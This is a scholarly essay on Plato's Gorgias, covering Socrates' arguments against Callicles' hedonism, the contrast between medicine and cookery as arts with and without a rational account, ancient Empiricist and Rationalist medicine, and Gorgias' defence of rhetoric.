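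Jenks still thinks the argument succeeds with a slight modification. Socrates needs to show only that some pleasures occur together with pains, and that goods never occur together with the corresponding evils. Aristotle's later objection, that we can enjoy a pleasant smell without first suffering from a bad one, would then not matter. Terence Irwin, a translator of the dialogue, objects that a person can be well off in some ways and badly off in others. Jenks replies that these are different respects, as when a man has plenty of money but no friends. Similarly, a patient halfway through a course of antibiotics feels better but still has an infection. The drinker's pleasure and pain, by contrast, are both physical, and he feels them in the same place.

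But we can make the same kind of distinction for the drinker, who enjoys the water he is drinking and suffers from his remaining thirst. If this counts as having pleasure and pain together, it is hard to see why the half-cured patient does not have good and bad together.

The argument is a problem for someone who thinks that a person fares well whenever he is enjoying himself. On that view the drinker fares well and badly at once, which Callicles has agreed is impossible. But a hedonist may instead judge how a person fares by whether his pleasures outweigh his pains. Pleasures cannot both outweigh pains and be outweighed by them, so this hedonist can agree that nobody fares well and badly at once and still define both in terms of pleasure.

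### The coward's pleasure

Socrates suspects that Callicles does not really accept this conclusion, so he offers another argument (497d–499b):

1. Good people are good because good things are present in them, as beautiful people are beautiful because beauty is present in them. Bad people are bad because bad things are present.
2. Brave and intelligent people are good, and cowards and fools are bad.
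3. Fools feel about as much pleasure and pain as intelligent people do. Cowards feel about as much as the brave, or perhaps more, since they are more distressed when an enemy advances and more pleased when he withdraws.
4. Callicles says that pleasures are the good things and pains are the bad things.
5. So people who feel pleasure are good and people who feel pain are bad, in proportion to how much they feel.
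6. So cowards and fools are about as good as the brave and intelligent, and cowards may even be better.

Callicles cannot accept this, because he admires courage and intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the argument as simple and elegant, and as revealing the deepest problem with his position. He urges people to pursue both pleasure and the virtues of his superior man, although these sometimes conflict.

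Seregin accepts that the conclusion follows, but points out that a hedonist need not agree that good things make people good. Socrates believes this himself and repeats it at 506c–d, where he says that the pleasant is what pleases us when present, and the good is what makes us good. A hedonist thinks that good things are those that make us feel good. He can say that a coward enjoying the enemy's retreat has something good without saying that the coward is a good man. Seregin finds the same assumption in the *Philebus*, where Socrates treats it as absurd to call a man bad whenever he is in pain, even if he is the best of men. The Stoics later argued similarly that, because wealth and other gifts of chance do not make anyone good, they are not good.

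Callicles might also have said that courage and intelligence are good only as means to pleasure, since at 492a he had introduced them as what a man needs to satisfy large desires. Seregin notes that he could then have denied that cowards and fools enjoy themselves as much as brave and intelligent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds this reply implausible, both because Greek cities were often at war and a coward might well have lived longer, and because Callicles admires his hero too much to value his courage only for its results. The second point seems right, and it explains why Callicles does not try the reply. But Socrates' evidence about pleasure is weak. A coward may be more relieved than a brave man on the day the enemy withdraws, but this is little evidence of which of them enjoys life more.

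Socrates catches Callicles in a contradiction, but only because Callicles admires something besides pleasure. Jenks reports that most commentators agree that the argument refutes Callicles but not pure hedonism.

### Counting pleasure over a whole life

A hedonist could add up the pleasures and pains of a whole life. He could then agree that some pleasures are worse than others, meaning only that they lead to less pleasure in the long run. Scholars often associate this view with Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who proposed comparing pleasures by measures such as intensity and duration. Jenks reports that Irwin and Gerasimos Santas blame a lack of philosophical imagination for Plato's failure to give Callicles this position. Kahn also notices the omission but suggests that cold calculation would not suit a man as hot-blooded as Callicles.

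Plato describes this kind of calculation in the *Protagoras*. Socrates asks why ordinary people choose what they know is worse and say that pleasure overcame them. He assumes for the sake of argument that they weigh only pleasures and pains. Socrates compares their mistake to an error of eyesight. A pleasure available now seems larger than a later one, just as nearby objects look larger than distant ones. A person with an art of measurement (*metretike techne*) could correct for the distance and choose the course with more pleasure overall (356b–357e).

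O'Reilly attributes the illusion to time. Someone tempted by a second slice of cake overrates the pleasure of eating it because it is near, and underrates the sickness that will follow. Jessica Moss, another interpreter, thinks that pleasure is especially deceptive, so someone who has measured correctly may still want the cake. O'Reilly replies that someone who measures correctly comes to see the cake as less valuable, and that nearness distorts how we see other goods too. For example, a person might pursue a small honour now and give up a great one years away.

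Jenks argues that Socrates has already ruled out an art of measuring pleasures by showing that pleasure and pain can occur together, as when a thirsty person drinks, while good and bad cannot. If "good" does not mean "pleasant", a better pleasure cannot just be a more pleasant one. But the argument about thirst does not defeat a hedonist who judges by whether pleasures outweigh pains, so it does not rule out a measuring art. Neither does the argument about cowards, unless the hedonist agrees that good things make people good.

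Callicles could not easily take up the measuring art. He recommends letting every desire grow as large as possible, but a person who measured would sometimes have to refuse a desire or keep it small because satisfying it would cause too much pain later. He would also need to remember reliably how much pain had followed past pleasures, which the forgetful souls in the fable of the sieve cannot do. O'Reilly suggests that the *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias* criticize different things about planning a life for pleasure, which would help explain why Socrates is more hopeful about measuring pleasures in the *Protagoras*. Some scholars go further and interpret the arguments against Callicles in a way that lets Socrates remain a hedonist in both dialogues. Seregin rejects this interpretation outright and attributes it to a wish to make the *Gorgias* agree with the *Protagoras*.

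A hedonist with an art of measuring pleasures and pains could still object to the cook. If a rich dinner gives a man an hour's enjoyment and a month's illness, he is worse off even if pleasure is all that matters, and the doctor serves his pleasure better than the cook does. Socrates says that flattery baits people with the pleasure of the moment (464d). To explain what is wrong with that, he needs to show only that the pleasure of the moment is not the good.

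Socrates needs more than this for the soul. Suppose a politician flatters the Athenians for forty years, grows rich and powerful, and enjoys every day of it, as do the Athenians. If no pain offset that pleasure, a hedonist would have no objection. Socrates would still say that the citizens' souls were in bad condition. He can say this only if the good condition of a soul is something other than a pleasant life, however long and carefully planned.

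### Good pleasures and bad ones

After the argument about cowards, Callicles changes his position (499b). He says that he has only been humouring Socrates and that, like everybody else, he thinks some pleasures are better than others. Socrates calls him a rascal for saying different things at different times, but accepts the new answer.

Socrates then asks what makes a pleasure good or bad. Callicles agrees that good pleasures are the beneficial ones. He accepts that a pleasure of eating or drinking is good if it produces health, strength or some other bodily excellence, and bad if it does the opposite. The same holds for pains, so people should choose some pains as well as some pleasures. Callicles also accepts Socrates and Polus's earlier conclusion that we should do everything for the sake of the good. It follows that we should pursue pleasure for the sake of the good, not the other way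 round (500a).

Callicles did not have to agree to all of this. Santas observes that a hedonist could admit some pleasures are better than others if he meant that they are more pleasant. Callicles could then have said that health is useful because a healthy man can enjoy himself more. Instead he lets Socrates treat health and strength as good in their own right. Socrates relies on these concessions for the rest of the conversation, though he obtained them more easily than his two arguments would justify.

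Socrates now asks whether anyone can tell good pleasures from bad or whether this takes an expert in each case. Callicles says it takes an expert. The Greek word is *technikos*, a person with a *techne*, or art, so he has admitted that choosing among pleasures requires an art. He gives no reason, and he may be conceding too much, since people with no training know that heavy drinking will make them ill. His answer is more plausible where the harm is slow or hard to trace, as it can be with food, which is why a doctor may have to restrict what a patient eats.

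Socrates immediately returns to his earlier contrast between cookery, which provides pleasure without knowledge of what is better or worse, and medicine, which requires knowledge of what is good and bad (500b). Callicles can no longer reply that the cook does people good simply by pleasing them.

Socrates thinks some pleasures are good, and he wants people to choose them. Even the contented man in his second image has jars full of wine and honey. O'Reilly argues that Plato never rejects pleasure as a whole, and that in later dialogues he grows more suspicious of some kinds and more enthusiastic about others. Socrates does not mind if a healthy dinner is also delicious, but he objects to the cook because the cook would serve the same dinner even if it were harmful, as long as people liked it.

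## What it means to give a rational account

Socrates tells Polus at 465a, and Callicles more fully at 500e–501c, that the cook has no account of what he serves. Both times he treats this as enough to show that cookery is not an art. The criticism would hold even if all the food were wholesome.

### The two statements

At 465a Socrates says that those who practise flattery have no account of the real nature of the things they use, and so cannot give the cause of any of them. He adds that he will not call anything *alogon* an art. Lamb translates the word as "irrational", which sounds like an insult in English, but here it means "without a *logos*", or account, which even a sensible cook may lack.

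In the later passage Plato brings in the patient. Socrates says that medicine has examined the nature of the person it treats and the cause of what it does, and can give an account of both. Cookery, he says, aims at pleasure but has examined neither its nature nor its cause. It relies on routine and experience to keep a memory of what usually happens, and it hardly distinguishes one thing from another. The Greek verb for "distinguish" here can also mean "count up". Together, the two passages require a doctor to know what the food is like, what the patient's body is like, and how the food acts on the body.

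The Greek of 465a is awkward, and scholars still dispute it. In the manuscripts, flattery has no account "by which it applies what it applies", and a clause about the nature of these things follows. The sixteenth-century scholar Janus Cornarius changed the wording so that flattery simply has no account of the things it applies. Dodds inserted the word "or", so that flattery has no account of what it treats or of what it applies. Grimaudo (2016), in *Sul testo di Platone Gorgia 465a 3-4*, defends the manuscripts against both changes by comparing other passages in the dialogue.

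Dodds' version puts the patient into the first statement to match the second. He had some reason to do this, since Socrates tells Callicles that he is repeating what he said before, but people often add details when they repeat themselves. The overall requirement is the same on any of these readings, because Socrates mentions the patient at 501a anyway.

Doctors had already made a similar demand. *A Textual Note to Plato, Gorgias 465a4* (2015) refers readers to a chapter of *On Ancient Medicine* on explanatory knowledge. The ancient writer says a doctor should know not only that eating too much cheese is bad for someone, but also what harm it does, why, and what in the body it disagrees with.

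### Gruel for a fever

Suppose a man has a fever. His doctor prescribes thin barley gruel, as Greek doctors often did. His cook brings him barley gruel too, but thickens it with cheese and honey.

If we ask the doctor why he chose gruel, he might say that the fever has heated and dried the patient's body, and that thin gruel is moist and easy to digest, so it will feed him without making him hotter. Any part of this explanation could be false, but we can question each part separately. The cook says that people with a fever refuse most food but usually finish the dish he made, and he is probably right. But if we ask why they like it, he can only tell us about more people who liked it.

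Suppose the fever is worse on the third day. The doctor can go back over his reasoning. Perhaps the fever has a different origin, the gruel is too thick for a man this weak, or he gave it at the wrong stage of the illness. Each possibility suggests a different change to the treatment. The cook does not count the worse fever as a failure if the man has emptied the bowl. If the bowl comes back full, he tries another dish that people have enjoyed before, and a good cook may soon find one the man will eat.

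The doctor can also teach more than the cook can. The cook can give an apprentice his recipe and supervise him until the gruel tastes right. The doctor can do the same, but he can also teach a pupil what to look for in a patient, so that the pupil can adjust the food for someone neither of them has met before.

So far the cook differs from the doctor in two ways, since he has no account and he watches the wrong result. Suppose he corrects the second by noticing who recovers, and leaves out the cheese because the people who ate it got worse. He now serves the same gruel as the doctor, for the patient's good, but he still cannot say why it helps. Plato discusses someone like this in the *Laws*, though Socrates does not in the *Gorgias*.

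### The two kinds of doctor in the *Laws*

In Plato's *Laws* (720a–e), the main speaker, an unnamed visitor from Athens, distinguishes doctors from their assistants, whom people also call doctors. The assistants, who may be slaves or free men, learn by watching their masters and by practice, without studying nature. Slaves usually get their treatment from slave assistants, who neither give nor receive any account of the illness. They prescribe from experience, as confidently as if they had exact knowledge, and hurry off to the next patient.

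The free doctor mostly treats free men. He investigates the disease from its beginning and according to nature. He talks with the patient and the patient's friends, learns from them, and teaches the patient as much as he can. He prescribes nothing until the patient agrees, and he keeps persuading him until the treatment is complete.

The Athenian wants lawgivers to follow the free doctor's example, and he illustrates this with a marriage law. The short form requires a man to marry between thirty and thirty-five or pay a fine. The longer form adds that human beings share in immortality by leaving children behind. The Athenian compares the short form to a slave doctor's orders and recommends the longer one.

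The slave doctor is not a flatterer, because he does not ask whether his patients enjoy the treatment. He has no account, but he does not try to please either, and the scheme of arts and imitations in the *Gorgias* has no place for such a man. Plato also says that the assistants acquire their "art" by practice, so he is using *techne* more loosely in this passage than Socrates does with Polus. Plato never says that more of the slave doctor's patients die.

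In the *Gorgias*, Socrates wants the doctor to have an account, while the Athenian in the *Laws* also wants the free doctor to share it with the patient. Sharing it is partly a matter of respect for free men, but it also helps the treatment. A free doctor who thinks that the origin of a fever matters will ask the patient when it began and what he had been eating, whereas the slave doctor has no reason to ask.

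Later in the *Laws* (857c–d), Plato presents the opposing view through a doctor who works from experience. This doctor overhears the free doctor explaining a disease from its beginning and discussing the whole nature of the body, almost like a philosopher. He bursts out laughing and says that the free doctor is educating the patient, who "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". Cleinias, one of the new city's Cretan founders, asks whether he wouldn't be right to say so, and the Athenian answers, "Perhaps he would".

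The concession is only that a patient may not need a lecture. The free doctor could keep quiet and still use what he knows. But the man who laughs has treated people for years without such knowledge, and presumably many of them got well. If a doctor can cure fevers from experience, it is not obvious why he needs anything more.

### Success without theory

Plato's pupil Aristotle gave this objection its best-known form. In the *Metaphysics* (981a), he writes that experience seems in no way inferior to art in action, and that experienced people do better than those who have theory without experience. This is because treatment always deals with an individual. A doctor cures Callias or Socrates, and cures "man" only in the sense that each of them happens to be a man. Someone who knows the general rule but cannot recognise the case in front of him will often get the treatment wrong.

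Aristotle makes a similar point about food in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in a passage quoted in *Experience vs. Knowledge*. A man who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than a man who just knows that chicken is good for people.

Neither example counts against the doctor in the *Gorgias*. The man who cannot tell which meats are light does not know the nature of what he applies, so he fails the test at 465a. Plato also recommended experience along with theory. In the translation of the *Republic* in *The Complete Plato*, Socrates says that the best doctors have combined knowledge of their art with the greatest experience of disease since they were young. He thinks they should have had all sorts of diseases themselves.

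Aristotle ranks art above experience because experienced people know *that* something is so, while those with an art know *why*. He says this makes them wiser, but does not claim that it makes them more successful. Plato needs a stronger claim, since he uses the distinction to decide whom a sick man should trust.

In the third century BC some doctors began to deny that medicine needed the "why". They called themselves Empiricists, from *empeiria*. We know their arguments mainly from later writers, including the Roman encyclopaedist Celsus, in *De Medicina* (translated in 1935). Their opponents, the Rationalists, thought a doctor had to know the hidden causes of disease, such as an imbalance in the body's elements or fluids. The Empiricists accepted evident causes, such as cold or overeating, but thought that nobody could discover the hidden ones. In their view "it does not matter what produces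 the disease but what relieves it". They pointed out that the experts disagreed about hidden causes and yet cured people all the same. They also argued that practice makes a doctor, just as it makes a farmer or a ship's pilot.

The Empiricists also used the feeding of fever patients to explain how medicine began. Before there were doctors, some sick people ate in the first days of an illness and others did not, and those who did not fared better. Some ate during the fever, some shortly before it and some after it had gone, and the last group did best. Careful observers noticed this day after day and began to prescribe accordingly. On this account, people could know when to give our patient his gruel without knowing what a fever is.

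The doctor's explanation also depends on what digestion is, and the Rationalists could not agree about that. Celsus lists theories that the stomach grinds food, that food rots there, that heat cooks it, and that the body distributes it raw. He reports that each theory led to a different choice of food. The Empiricists did not think the choice depended on these theories, according to Kupreeva's *Galen's Empiricist Background*, which studies a debate that the doctor Galen wrote down as a student in the second century AD. The Empiricist asks why doctors who disagree about digestion still agree about which foods are easy to digest. He concludes that they must have learnt this from experience, since their theories conflict.

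A serious objection to Socrates is that two doctors might prescribe the same gruel and give incompatible reasons for it. At least one of them would then have a false account, but if both patients recover, the account seems to have contributed nothing.

### What an account adds

Plato can answer that besides curing the usual case, we want a doctor to correct mistakes, deal with new cases, teach, and know when to stop.

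A doctor who can give an account of his treatment is better able to correct a mistake than someone who merely repeats a routine, because he knows where to look. In the *Statesman*, Plato imagines a city that fixes the rules of medicine and navigation in writing and prosecutes anyone who inquires further, so its doctors could not find out that a rule was wrong.

But the Empiricists, as Kupreeva explains, recorded whether a result followed always, usually, half the time or rarely, and they kept track of contrary cases. Plato's cook remembers only what usually happens and hardly counts anything. The Empiricists even called their most skilled kind of experience *tribike empeiria*, "practised experience", which combines the two words Socrates uses to belittle cookery.

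Records can also correct a theory. Jeremy Howick gives a modern example in the James Lind Library's *Aulus Cornelius Celsus and empirical and dogmatic medicine*. Doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress abnormal heart rhythms. They had an account of why this should save lives, and learned that it was wrong only when trials showed that the drugs increased deaths. But records can mislead too. Howick quotes the Persian doctor al-Razi, who bled one group of patients with signs of approaching meningitis and deliberately left another group unbled. Al-Razi reported that he had saved the first group and that everyone in the second developed the disease. Correction therefore requires both records and a rational account, so Plato can give the account only part of the credit.

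Plato has a better reply when it comes to new cases. The Empiricists said that a doctor who met an unknown disease should try the remedies for the known disease it most resembled. But an unfamiliar fever will resemble several others in different ways. In a Rationalist example that Kupreeva reports, lethargy before convulsions is not a sign of death, but lethargy after convulsions is a bad sign, so two patients with the same symptoms may have very different prospects. An Empiricist can record the order once he suspects that it matters, but he cannot record everything about everyone. Celsus, who takes a middle position, makes the same criticism when he says that if similarity does help, someone has already reasoned about which diseases and remedies are alike. A doctor therefore needs some idea of which features matter, although this is much less than a theory of hidden causes.

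The Rationalist in Galen's debate also tried to show that no amount of experience could become an art. Both sides agreed that seeing gruel help one feverish patient is not expert knowledge. The Rationalist argued that if one case is not enough, and one more never makes the difference, then no number of cases will be enough. This is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. It proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that there are no heaps. The argument about similarity is a much better reason to think that piling up cases is not enough.

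The ability to teach distinguishes an art from a knack less clearly than Plato might hope. Cooks train apprentices, and the slave doctors in the *Laws* learnt from their masters, so Aristotle's claim that people with an art can teach and people with mere experience cannot is hard to believe as it stands. But a cook can teach an apprentice to judge when a recipe should change only for cases he has met himself. The Empiricists could teach some of what lay beyond their own experience by passing on records of other doctors' patients. An account still saves the pupil work, since he can learn one explanation instead of a hundred cases.

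Someone who knows what a remedy is for also knows when it is no longer needed. Our doctor gives thin gruel because the man is too hot and weak to digest much, so he will change to solid food when the fever goes and the man's strength returns. The cook remembers empty bowls, which gives him reason only to keep bringing more. This argument is strong against the cook whom Socrates describes but weak against the Empiricists, whose first discovery was about when to feed people. They knew when to stop because they were watching for recovery, and the cook would have learnt it too if he had done the same.

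### How much a doctor has to know

If Socrates means that a doctor must have the true and complete explanation, no Greek doctor had an art, and much of modern medicine would fail the same test. Howick points out that people knew fruit and vegetables prevented scurvy, and unpolished rice prevented beriberi, long before anyone understood how. He is arguing against philosophers who say that we need evidence of a mechanism as well as good results to know that a treatment works. On their view, Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who had his colleagues wash their hands, did not know that this prevented deaths from childbed fever, because he had no acceptable mechanism to explain it. They may be using "know" strictly, but more women would have died in a hospital that waited for the mechanism before adopting handwashing.

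The requirement would be too easy to meet, though, if any explanation counted. For centuries doctors bled and purged people and justified this by the four humours, the fluids thought to make up the body. Their account covered the patient, the remedy and the cause, but most of it was false.

A middle standard fits 501a fairly well. Socrates says there that medicine *has examined* the patient's nature and the cause of what it does, but he does not say that the examination is finished. Our doctor meets this standard if he can say what the gruel is meant to do and which features of the food and the patient determine whether it works. We should add that he must know what result would show him to be wrong. Socrates does not mention this requirement, but without it an explanation based on the humours would pass. Evident causes may be enough for such an account, and Celsus thought that doctors should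 rely on them in practice and keep the obscure causes for study.

A doctor can give a rational account of his treatment even if the patient dies. Roochnik (1994), in *Is Rhetoric an Art?*, cites Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, who says that we judge building and weaving by their results but not arts that involve guesswork, such as medicine, so a doctor whose treatment fails may still have done everything his art requires.

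This more modest standard admits real medicine, but it also admits people whom Socrates wanted to exclude. An Empiricist who has learnt that heavy meals make a new fever worse, and in which patients, comes close to meeting it. A cook who has worked out how fever affects taste, and adds honey to the gruel for that reason, might also come close.

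## Whether there can be an art of persuading or pleasing

Socrates makes two charges against a knack, that it lacks an account of what it does and that it aims at pleasure. The cook who adds honey because he knows how fever affects taste can explain his dish but is still only trying to please, so only the second charge applies to him. Whether he has an art depends on which charge makes something a knack, and Roochnik observes that Socrates never explains how the two are connected.

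### Four cases

Combining the charges gives four possibilities:

| | Aims at what is best | Aims at pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Can give an account | the doctor | the flatterer with a full science of taste |
| Cannot give an account | the well-meaning amateur | the routine cook |

The doctor and the routine cook are the two cases that Socrates described to Polus.

The amateur might be a neighbour who treats fevers with thin gruel because her earlier patients recovered. Like the slave doctor in the *Laws*, she has no art by the test at 465a, but she is not flattering anyone. So a knack is not always flattery, although Socrates usually mentions the two together. Her example also shows that good intentions do not turn a knack into an art.

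A politician can be an amateur of this kind too. He may honestly want what is best for Athens and know from long practice how to hold a crowd's attention, yet have no idea what makes a city better. Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato’s Gorgias?*, argues that better motives would not clear a speaker of the charge of flattery. When Callicles urges Socrates to go into public speaking, Socrates replies that such a life would be servile and flattering, though his motives would be far better than those of Callicles. On Dow's reading, Socrates rejects the practice of persuading crowds who lack knowledge when there is no time to teach them. If that is right, "aiming at pleasure" describes the job rather than the speaker's motives.

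The hard case that remains is someone who has an account of what he does and uses it only to please. Suppose a cook learns how salt, fat and sweetness act on the tongue, why illness dulls some flavours and not others, and why one guest loves vinegar and another hates it. He can correct a dish that fails, cook for a stranger, and teach all this to a pupil, but he does not care whether the dinner makes anyone ill. An orator might similarly be able to explain why this jury will pity this defendant, but not care whether the defendant is guilty.

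### Arts that do nobody any good

In *The Good-Directedness of Techne and the Status of Rhetoric in the Platonic Dialogues* (2019), Emily Hulme Kozey argues that an art in Plato does not have to aim at the good. Medicine and weaving are beneficial, and the art of politics is good without qualification, but Plato also counts neutral practices such as drama as arts, and in the *Sophist* he includes piracy. She concludes that rhetoric fails to be an art in the *Gorgias* solely because it lacks a rational account. *Defining Rhetoric Dialectically* (2025) similarly argues that Socrates' criticism of rhetoric comes from his conception of expertise, not his moral outlook. On this view, a cook who had a science of taste would have an art.

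The piracy passage (222c) comes from an attempt to define the sophist by dividing up the ways of acquiring things. A visitor from Elea, who leads the discussion in the *Sophist*, counts hunting among these ways, and the hunting of human beings as one kind of hunting. Some hunters of people use force, such as pirates, kidnappers and tyrants. Others use persuasion in the courts, in the Assembly or in private, and the Visitor says that they have an art of persuasion. A few lines later he describes people who use pleasure as bait and ask only for their keep. He thinks everyone would call this flattery, or an art of making things pleasant (222e–223a). This is closer to our case than piracy because here a character in Plato calls flattery an art.

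But the Visitor also says that his method does not rank arts by their value, and that a general and a louse-catcher are equally good examples of a hunter (227a–b). Someone who sorts occupations this way may use the word *techne* more broadly than Socrates does when he denies it to cooks. In a later article, *Is Farming a Technē?* (2022), summarised on PhilPeople, Hulme Kozey argues that Plato and Aristotle sometimes grant that farming is an art and sometimes deny it because the everyday category had central and marginal members. Piracy could be a marginal member too. In that case the *Sophist* would show only how far Greek speakers could stretch the word, which would not be enough for her argument.

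*The Sophist's Puzzling Episteme in the Sophist* raises a related difficulty about *Sophist* 233c–d, where the Visitor and Theaetetus agree that the sophist has a *doxastike episteme*. Translators often take this to mean that he only seems to have knowledge. The article argues from the form of the Greek adjective that it means a real ability to form and use judgements, though not knowledge of what the judgements are about. Some critics object that Plato could not have believed this, given what he says in the *Gorgias*. The article replies that other dialogues do not determine what the Visitor says. That is reasonable, but for the same reason we should be slow to use the *Sophist* to decide what Socrates means in the *Gorgias*.

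The *Gorgias* itself has better evidence. Socrates lists arithmetic and draughts among the arts, and nobody supposes that draughts improves people. Later he describes a ship's pilot who brings his passengers home safely and charges a modest fare (511d–512b). The pilot is modest because he does not know which of them he has helped by saving them from drowning. A man with an incurable disease of body or soul might have been better off drowning. Yet Socrates says that the pilot has an art. He even asks what "art" would protect a man from being wronged, and answers that the man must either rule the city or befriend those who do, which under a despot means learning to share the despot's likes and dislikes (510a–d). Socrates may be using the word loosely there, since this is very close to flattery.

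### Whether an art must serve what it deals with

Many scholars, including Raphael Woolf in *Why Is Rhetoric Not a Skill?* (2004), have thought that an art in the *Gorgias* must aim at the good. Barney, in *Gorgias’ Defense*, also thinks an art has a good end. She describes an art in Plato's sense as systematic knowledge directed at an end of its own, such as health, which is always some properly ordered condition.

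People who hold this view can appeal to Book I of the *Republic*. Thrasymachus, who claims that justice is the advantage of the stronger, has said that craftsmen, strictly speaking, never make mistakes. When a doctor gets a treatment wrong, his knowledge has failed him and he is not at that moment a doctor. Socrates adopts this strict way of speaking and argues as follows (341c–342e):

1. A doctor in the strict sense treats the sick. Making money is something else he does.
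2. People discovered medicine because bodies are defective and need something to look after them.
3. An art has no defect of its own, so it does not need to look after itself.
4. So medicine seeks the advantage of the body, and the art of caring for horses seeks the advantage of horses.
5. Each art rules over the thing it deals with.
6. So every art, including ruling, seeks the advantage of the weaker party that it rules.

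If every art seeks the advantage of those it serves, there cannot be an art of flattery, because even a cook who had a science of taste would not seek the diner's advantage.

Thrasymachus replies that shepherds fatten their sheep to be eaten. Socrates answers that a shepherd, as a shepherd, considers only what is best for the sheep. If he thinks about dinner, he is thinking as a guest at a feast, and if he thinks about the price, as a trader. He adds that craftsmen earn their pay through a further art, wage-earning, which they practise alongside their own (345c–347a).

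It is hard to believe that every art benefits what it looks after. A fisherman's skill does not benefit the fish. Wage-earning also looks like a counterexample, because Socrates calls it an art and it benefits the person who practises it. He could reply that this art looks after the earner, but then a pirate could also claim that piracy looks after the pirate.

Nawar writes in *Thrasymachus’ Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic I* that commentators usually consider these arguments extremely weak. He thinks they are much stronger, partly because Socrates relies on what Thrasymachus has already said about skill. This may make the arguments work as a reply to Thrasymachus, but they are less useful here, since arguments that depend on an opponent's premises do not show what Plato thought about all arts.

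The strict way of speaking also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a courtier has studied medicine and knows exactly why rich sauces are killing his patron, but serves them because the patron loves them. Socrates can say that the courtier is not acting as a doctor, but the courtier might still be practising some other art. Earlier in the same book, Socrates argues that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at secretly producing it (333e).

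The *Gorgias* favours Hulme Kozey's reading at 465a. The only reason Socrates gives there for denying that flattery is an art is that it has no account, and he calls it disgraceful because it aims at pleasure. His complaint at 501a that cookery has not examined pleasure would also be odd if examining it could make no difference to whether cookery is an art.

The lines that follow (501b) suggest the opposite. Socrates asks whether there are similar practices concerned with the soul. Some belong to art and take thought for what is best for the soul, while others ignore this and have examined only the soul's pleasure and how it might come about. Socrates contrasts the people who follow this second kind of practice with those who have an art, even though they have studied how to please. Hulme Kozey could reply that someone may study how to produce a pleasure without finding out what it is or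 what causes it. But Socrates describes the practices that belong to art by what they seek rather than by what they can explain.

Navigation and draughts are arts in the *Gorgias* even though they improve nobody, so a good aim is a condition of the four arts that care for the body or soul, not of art in general. A cook who understands taste may therefore have an art of producing pleasure, but it is not an art of care, and he is still a flatterer if he lets people think it is.

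### Whether pleasure has a science

All this assumes that a full science of pleasing is possible. Roochnik reports that Dodds and J. C. B. Gosling both doubted it. Dodds wrote that people's likes and dislikes are unpredictable, and Gosling that there is no general account of what pleases people, so no rule can guarantee success. If they are right, the troublesome case in the table never occurs. Anyone who aimed at pleasure would be unable to give an account of what he was doing, so the two charges would amount to one.

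Sharples finds the same thought in Book VI of the *Republic*, where Socrates compares sophists to the keepers of a huge, powerful animal, which stands for the general public. The keepers learn by experience which sounds calm it and which enrage it, and they call this wisdom and teach it as an art. Sharples says that they can rely only on what has worked before, because Plato held that public opinion is irrational and that there can be no rational science of something irrational.

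The irrationality of pleasure does not seem enough to rule out an art of producing it. Fevers are not rational either, yet Plato thinks there is a science of them. Foolish people's pleasures may still have quite regular causes. Plato sorts pleasures into kinds and discusses how they arise in the *Philebus*, and in the *Protagoras* Socrates imagines an art of measuring them. We may never be able to predict what a particular guest will enjoy tonight, but a doctor cannot always predict how a particular patient will respond to gruel. If medicine can be an art without guaranteeing success, unpredictable tastes do not rule out an art of pleasing.

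### A power like boxing

Gorgias has a different reason for rejecting Socrates' second charge. He thinks rhetoric is a power to persuade, which people can use for good or ill. He tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to visit patients who would not drink their medicine or let the doctor cut or burn them, and that he persuaded them by rhetoric alone when the doctor could not (456b).

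Gorgias's story of persuading a patient to accept cautery supports his side. Nobody submits to cautery for immediate pleasure, so a speech that persuades a man to undergo it is not baiting him with pleasure, even if he enjoys listening. The patient benefits, and without Gorgias he might have died. But the doctor decided what the patient needed. The free doctor in the *Laws* also persuades his patients, but by teaching them about the illness, and Gorgias does not claim to know anything about illness. He then says that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of public doctor, the orator would win, so the power that got the patient treated could also give him a doctor who knew no medicine.

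Gorgias then defends his profession (456c–457c). He argues that a man who has learnt boxing should not hit his friends just because he can. If he goes home from the wrestling school and beats his father and mother, the city should not hate or exile his trainer, who taught him boxing for use against enemies and wrongdoers. Similarly, an orator could rob doctors of their reputation, but he ought not to, and if he does, people should punish him and not his teacher.

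Barney separates two arguments here, and thinks both fail. The first compares rhetoric with boxing, and the second claims that a teacher is blameless if he passes on a skill for just use. Boxing trainers escape blame because their pupils hardly ever attack their parents, but pupils of rhetoric misuse it often enough that Gorgias expects the complaint before anyone has made it. And if citizens need rhetoric to defend themselves, somebody must be using it to attack them. Against the second argument, Gorgias mentions nothing he does to ensure that his pupils use rhetoric justly. Olympiodorus, an ancient commentator on the dialogue, remarked that teachers of rhetoric would be blameless if they told their pupils not to misuse it, but that they give no such warning.

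Gorgias has just made promises about rhetoric that weaken his defence. He told Socrates that it will make the doctor and the trainer your slaves, and that the businessman will make money for you instead of himself (452e). Barney compares the defence to the small print on an over-promoted drug. She also thinks Gorgias never decides whether rhetoric is a tool for getting other people to serve your interests or an expertise in justice that benefits the whole city. Socrates refutes him by using each view against the other.

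Aristophanes' comedy the *Clouds* had already shown Plato's readers a pupil who beats his father. Young Pheidippides learns the unjust way of arguing at Socrates' school, thrashes his father, and then proves that he was right to do it. When he offers to beat his mother too, his father burns the school down. Barney thinks that Gorgias is answering this play, and misrepresenting it. Aristophanes presented the skill itself as a way of hurting people, not merely as a useful skill that some pupils abuse.

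Writers continued to use this defence for centuries. Isocrates used it twice, arguing in *Nicocles* that we should not condemn speech because some people misuse it, just as we do not condemn strength because some strong men hit people. Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* (1355b) that all good things except virtue, including health, wealth and the skill of a general, can do great harm when misused. Quintilian took the argument furthest, saying that if we reject whatever can do harm, we should also give up eating, because food sometimes makes us ill, and stay out of houses, because they sometimes fall down.

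As Barney points out, all three are attacking the principle that anything people can misuse is bad. They are right to attack it, but Plato does not rely on it in the *Gorgias*. He objects to rhetoric even when it works as intended, as Socrates thinks it does when a juror votes for the speech he most enjoyed. Plato does accept something like the principle elsewhere. In the *Meno* and the *Euthydemus*, Socrates argues that health and wealth are not good in themselves, because they can harm people who use them foolishly, and that only wisdom is good in itself.

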